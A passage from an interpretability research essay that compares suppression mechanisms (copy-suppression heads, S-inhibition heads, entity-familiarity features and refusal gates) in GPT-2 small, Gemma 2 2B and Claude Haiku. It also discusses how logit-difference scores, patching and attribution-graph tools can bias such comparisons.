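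The difference between two tokens' logits doesn't show whether a component raises one or lowers the other. The logit difference between Mary and John rises by 1 whether a head raises Mary's logit by 1 or lowers John's by 1. The score used to select Gemma's gates compares "Yes" with "No" in the same way, so a feature that lowers "Yes" could score the same as one that raises "No". The leading gates are active around the word "no" in the example texts, which helps determine which effect those features have. For any other component, researchers should report both logits relative to the vocabulary's average.

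The same equivalence applies to attention scores, because they also pass through a softmax, but not to feature activations, which have a fixed floor at zero. Lowering one feature would affect the model differently from raising all the others.

But the choice of features can still reverse a sign. Suppose "known" is a feature that ranges from 0 to 1, and "unknown" always equals 1 minus "known". Then

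−3 × known = −3 + 3 × unknown

If "known" and "unknown" are exact opposites, an inhibitory connection from "known" is equivalent to an excitatory connection from "unknown" with a lower baseline. Swapping values along a single familiarity direction in Gemma 2 2B therefore couldn't show whether familiarity inhibits refusals or unfamiliarity promotes them. In Haiku, the two groups of features weren't exact opposites, since the known-answer features were somewhat active even for Michael Batkin. So describing the connection as inhibitory is more informative there, though it still depends on which features the transcoder learned.

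### How much the tools explain

The evidence for negative heads and S-inhibition heads comes mostly from removing or patching whole heads. The evidence for known-entity features and "No" gates comes from transcoders. Each method finds some kinds of suppression more easily than others, so the apparent difference between GPT-2 and the larger models could partly be due to the methods.

Attribution graphs with frozen attention can't show attention inhibition, and a search for heads won't identify individual features that switch one another off. McDougall and colleagues also warn that methods that look only for components that help with a task can miss negative ones, such as a head that makes the right answer less likely.

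A circuit found by a fast method can leave out heads that help with the task. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* compares a fast attribution method, which took 4 seconds to find a small circuit for the name task, with a pruning method that took 2,921 seconds. At about the same size, the attribution circuit had a logit difference of 3.13, compared with 3.48 for the pruning circuit. The attribution method drops some of the S-inhibition heads, so a researcher who used only that method could underestimate how much attention inhibition matters.

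The number of suppressors also depends on the unit of analysis. L10H7 counts as one component that can lower almost any token, whereas Gemma has hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers that converge on a few gates. Describing L10H7 through the features it reads and writes might turn it into thousands of connections. Gemma's carriers, grouped by layer, would be only 24 components. The contrast between one suppressor and many is therefore weaker than it looks, although the resets in Gemma do show that many features contribute.

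Differences in the models' training create a similar problem. GPT-2 small never had the post-training that teaches an assistant to decline questions, so it couldn't have Haiku's default refusal. Anthropic's study of the entity circuit examined only the finished Haiku, so it can't show how much of the circuit was already there after pretraining. Gemma allows a better comparison because researchers examined both the base and post-trained models. They found that the leading gate responded much more weakly in the base model.

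But the tools can't explain all the differences between the cases. A single method, path patching, revealed both output suppression and attention inhibition in the same GPT-2 circuit, and removing the two kinds of heads had opposite effects. Attribution graphs likewise revealed both confidence reduction features and the override of a default in Haiku. Later work on attention also found inhibition in Haiku's concordance and discordance heads.

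It is still unclear whether the mechanisms not reported in a given model are absent or just haven't been found. Gemma 2 2B is a good model for checking this because its weights and transcoders are public and it has both a base and a chat version. Researchers could score all its attention heads for copy suppression, then use its transcoders to look for features that switch off a refusal. If both versions suppressed copying but only the chat version had a refusal that could be switched off, differences between GPT-2 and Haiku could no longer explain why the two mechanisms seem to arise at different stages of training.
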